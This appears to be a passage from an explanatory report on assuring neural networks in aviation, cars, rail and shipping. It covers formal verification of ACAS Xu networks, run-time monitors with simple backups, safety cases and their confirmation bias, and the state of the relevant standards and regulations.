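A test checks a network on one input, while a formal proof can cover every input in a range. An invented network with two units shows how. Its input d is the distance to another aircraft in kilometres, and it computes

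a = max(0, d − 3), b = max(0, 5 − d), output = b − a.

The system sounds an alert when the output is above 1. The claim to prove is that the alert always sounds when the other aircraft is within 3 kilometres. For any d from 0 to 3, d − 3 is zero or negative, so a = 0. In the same range b = 5 − d, which is at least 2. The output is therefore at least 2, so the alert sounds at every distance in the range, including those that no tester would think to try.

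Each unit is either "off", when its output is zero, or "on". Two units have four combinations, which a person can check by hand. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check one by one.

*Reluplex*, by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017), describes a way to avoid most of that work. Their program treats the network as a set of linear equations and settles whether a unit is on or off only when it has to. They tested it on 45 networks of 300 units each, trained to imitate the lookup table of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table.

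They proved, for example, that the networks they checked would not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Another property was false, and the program produced an input that violated it, which shows developers exactly where the network goes wrong. The program ran out of time on one property.

Provers have since become much faster. The best in VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, now settle most of the ACAS Xu checks in seconds or minutes. Provers also handle much larger networks that classify images, but there they usually check only that no tiny change in pixel brightness in one particular photograph would change its label, so a proof for one photograph of a cyclist does not cover photographs of other cyclists.

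Earlier proofs had mostly covered a single piece of advice at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) followed whole encounters, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the network then receives the new positions. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flew in a straight line. The earlier proofs were correct, but showing that the network gives sensible advice in a given situation does not show that it keeps the aircraft apart.

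Engineers also have to state the property they want to prove in mathematical form. They can do this for an encounter between two aircraft, because a few numbers describe the situation and the correct advice can be specified from them. No formula defines a pedestrian in a camera image or a correct reply to a worried pilot. The largest language models are also far too big for these methods. A proof applies to only one set of trained weights, so developers have to repeat it after every update. They also have to confirm that rounding on the vehicle's computer doesn't invalidate it.

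### A simple component that checks a complex one

Designers can also limit the damage from a network's errors instead of trying to prove the network correct. Lui Sha described this approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex component normally controls the system, but a run-time monitor switches control to a backup before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Both the monitor and the backup are simple enough for engineers to check by ordinary methods.

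Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a runway at 10 metres a second by following the centreline in a camera image. A separate monitor tracks the aircraft's position using satellite positioning and a map of the runway. The monitor can only brake, and it must do so in time to keep the wheels on the runway, so its designers need to work out when it must act.

- The runway is 45 metres wide and the outer wheels are 4 metres from the aircraft's centre, which leaves 18.5 metres on each side.
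- If the aircraft is heading up to 10 degrees off line and the monitor needs a second to react, it drifts up to 1.7 metres sideways in that time.
- Braking at 2 m/s² takes another 25 metres, during which it drifts up to 4.3 metres.
- The satellite position may be wrong by 2 metres.

The monitor must therefore brake once the aircraft's measured distance from the centreline exceeds 18.5 − 1.7 − 4.3 − 2 = 10.5 metres. If the assumptions hold, the wheels stay on the runway however badly the network steers. The engineers can support that claim without showing anything about the network's millions of numbers, but they must show that the heading never exceeds 10 degrees, perhaps by making the monitor check that as well.

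A monitor can also make testing practical. Suppose the network drifts dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the two fail independently, the aircraft leaves the runway once in 10 million hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a failure, while testing the parts separately would take 3,000 failure-free hours for the network and 30,000 failure-free trials for the monitor.

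The combined rate then depends mostly on whether the network and the monitor fail independently. If 1% of the network's dangerous drifts have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a shared power supply, the combined rate rises 100-fold, to about one in 100,000 hours. Separate sensors are therefore more valuable than a more sophisticated monitor that uses the same camera as the network.

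The runway monitor also does not check for another aircraft ahead. To do that, it would have to recognise the aircraft, so a component meant to be simple may need its own learned detector. Radar can help because it measures distance without identifying the object.

According to Frueh, Thomas Dietterich of the National Academies committee recommended guardrails of this kind, with a switch to a more reliable backup. The committee's report adds a milder response for cars, which should slow down and take more pictures when the learned component is very uncertain. That works only if the component's uncertainty is informative, which it often wasn't in the tests with glare.

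All of this requires a fallback that is safe when it is needed. A taxiing aircraft can stop. An aircraft on approach can usually break off and climb away, if it has enough fuel and the airspace above is clear. An aircraft moving at 140 knots (72 metres a second) on its take-off run would need 864 metres to stop if it slowed at 3 m/s². If only 600 metres of runway remain, it can no longer stop safely, so a monitor that rejects the network's steering has to provide other steering at once.

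Collision advice is even harder to monitor. If a monitor blocks an instruction to climb, the crew may get no instruction and keep converging with the other aircraft, or they may be told to descend, which may be worse. The monitor can select the right response only by solving the collision problem itself. This is feasible for two aircraft because ACAS X already has a table that engineers can inspect. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid for ACAS Xu that uses a neural network but keeps part of the table for situations where the network is not dependable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also treats safety nets as a design solution for certifying neural networks. But if the table fits in the aircraft's memory, it is simpler to use the table alone. No such table exists for a model that interprets radio calls, weather and video together.

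### Safety cases and their bias

A safety case is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated operating domain. It brings together test results, proofs and monitors, each of which supports part of the claim. The top claim might be that a car is acceptably safe without a driver on certain motorways in daylight. It rests on smaller claims, for example that the car detects stationary vehicles in time and that it can stop safely if a camera fails. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is enough.

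UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 and drafted under the lead of Phil Koopman, applies this approach to vehicles without a human driver. It gives long lists of hazards and mistakes that the argument must address, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. Developers must also choose indicators that would reveal a false claim in the case once the car is on the road.

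ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, such as when a working camera cannot see a car in low sun. Developers following ISO 21448 are supposed to search for unknown dangerous situations as well as reduce the known ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their data. A company that follows all three must still decide for itself how much remaining risk is acceptable.

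Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to find it. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

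The criticism applies to any assurance that a developer writes about its own product, including a test report written to satisfy a checklist. A safety case at least sets out the reasoning, so outsiders can challenge it. The company removes that benefit if it keeps the case secret or chooses an assessor who depends on its goodwill. Regulators could also require people who earn nothing from approval to write a second document making the strongest case that the system is unsafe.

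Indicators from real use are a further defence because they can show that a specific safety claim is wrong. If Waymo's safety case had claimed that its cars stay stopped for school buses, and the company had counted every violation, the first incident in September 2025 would have shown that the claim was wrong, whatever the overall crash rate was.

### What the rules now accept

The FAA has no special regulation for AI in aircraft. It applies its existing certification process and settles new questions project by project. For instance, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a function of grade D, one step above no safety effect, where a poor suggestion mostly wastes fuel and pilots have ample time to ignore it. The agreement is therefore a useful precedent for the paperwork but offers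 little guidance on urgent advice. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will start with learned AI.

SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, the standard that both regulators may adopt. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December. The first issue covers only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, at grade C or lower, and leaves out human factors. A false instruction to climb could contribute to a collision, so engineers would probably grade any system that gives such instructions above C, which would put learned cockpit collision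 warnings outside the scope of the first issue.

The EU AI Act mostly works through existing transport law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Similar articles cover cars, trains and marine equipment. However, the Act directly lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk, although lawmakers have postponed the duties that come with that listing.

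Moving the requirements into other laws can leave gaps in protection. In 2026 the EU moved machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into machinery law. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a worker, and that leaves no record of why. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking.

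Road rules are much more open to learned components. UN Regulation 152 sets performance tests for automatic emergency braking but doesn't prescribe how the car must recognise a pedestrian. Carmakers widely use neural networks for this task. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways without the driver's continuous attention. If the driver must take over for a foreseeable reason, the car must normally give them at least ten seconds before it starts to stop on its own. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving, which would require manufacturers to present a safety case and to monitor their vehicles in use.

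Rail is stricter. The European software standard EN 50128 listed AI fault correction as not recommended for safety functions, and driverless metros rely on conventional signalling. The International Maritime Organization plans a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a binding one in force from 2032. The collision rules at sea still require a proper look-out "by sight and hearing".

| Rules | Status | Learned components in urgent functions? |
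|---|---|---|
| FAA certification | In force, project by project | No general ban, but the Collins precedent is a low-risk, slow function |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft | Not at the two highest grades |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Not where failure could be catastrophic |
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | Mostly left to transport law |
| UN Regulations 152 and 157 | In force in countries that apply them | Yes, if the vehicle passes the tests and audits |
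| European rail software standards | In use | Effectively not in signalling |
| International shipping code | Voluntary first, binding from 2032 | No binding rule specific to AI yet |

The contrast between roads and aviation comes partly from habit, since road regulators test finished vehicles and aviation regulators examine how engineers built each part. It also reflects the hazards, because a car can usually brake safely when something goes wrong, and it is compared with human drivers, whose safety standard is low. An airliner cannot stop in flight, and its pilots set a higher standard.

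### Evidence for each arrangement

The evidence a regulator would need for an urgent function depends on who acts on the output. If a pilot must act, a proof about the network doesn't show that the pilot will respond in time. Trials with pilots can test that, but they are irrelevant to a car that brakes by itself. The table lists the evidence needed in each of the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Evidence about the system | Evidence about people | Evidence about limits and fallback |
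|---|---|---|---|
| The system informs | Rates of missed hazards and false alarms in each part of the operating domain | Users notice the information and don't treat silence as an all-clear | A clear signal when the system stops working |
| The system advises and a person acts | Rate of wrong advice, including in rare conditions, and proofs where engineers can state the right advice in numbers | Catch rates and response times in realistic trials, with rare errors and the real time budget | An independent check on the advice, and a practised procedure for when it is missing |
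| The system acts and a person supervises | Rate of errors that need intervention, and how early each becomes visible | Interventions after long uneventful periods, including by the slowest users | Alerts that come early enough, and protection that continues until the person has full control |
| The system acts alone | Failure rate of the whole system against the agreed target, with separate results for unusual conditions | Remote staff, if any, can cope when many vehicles need help at once | A monitor with separate sensors, and a fallback that is safe wherever the system may have to use it |
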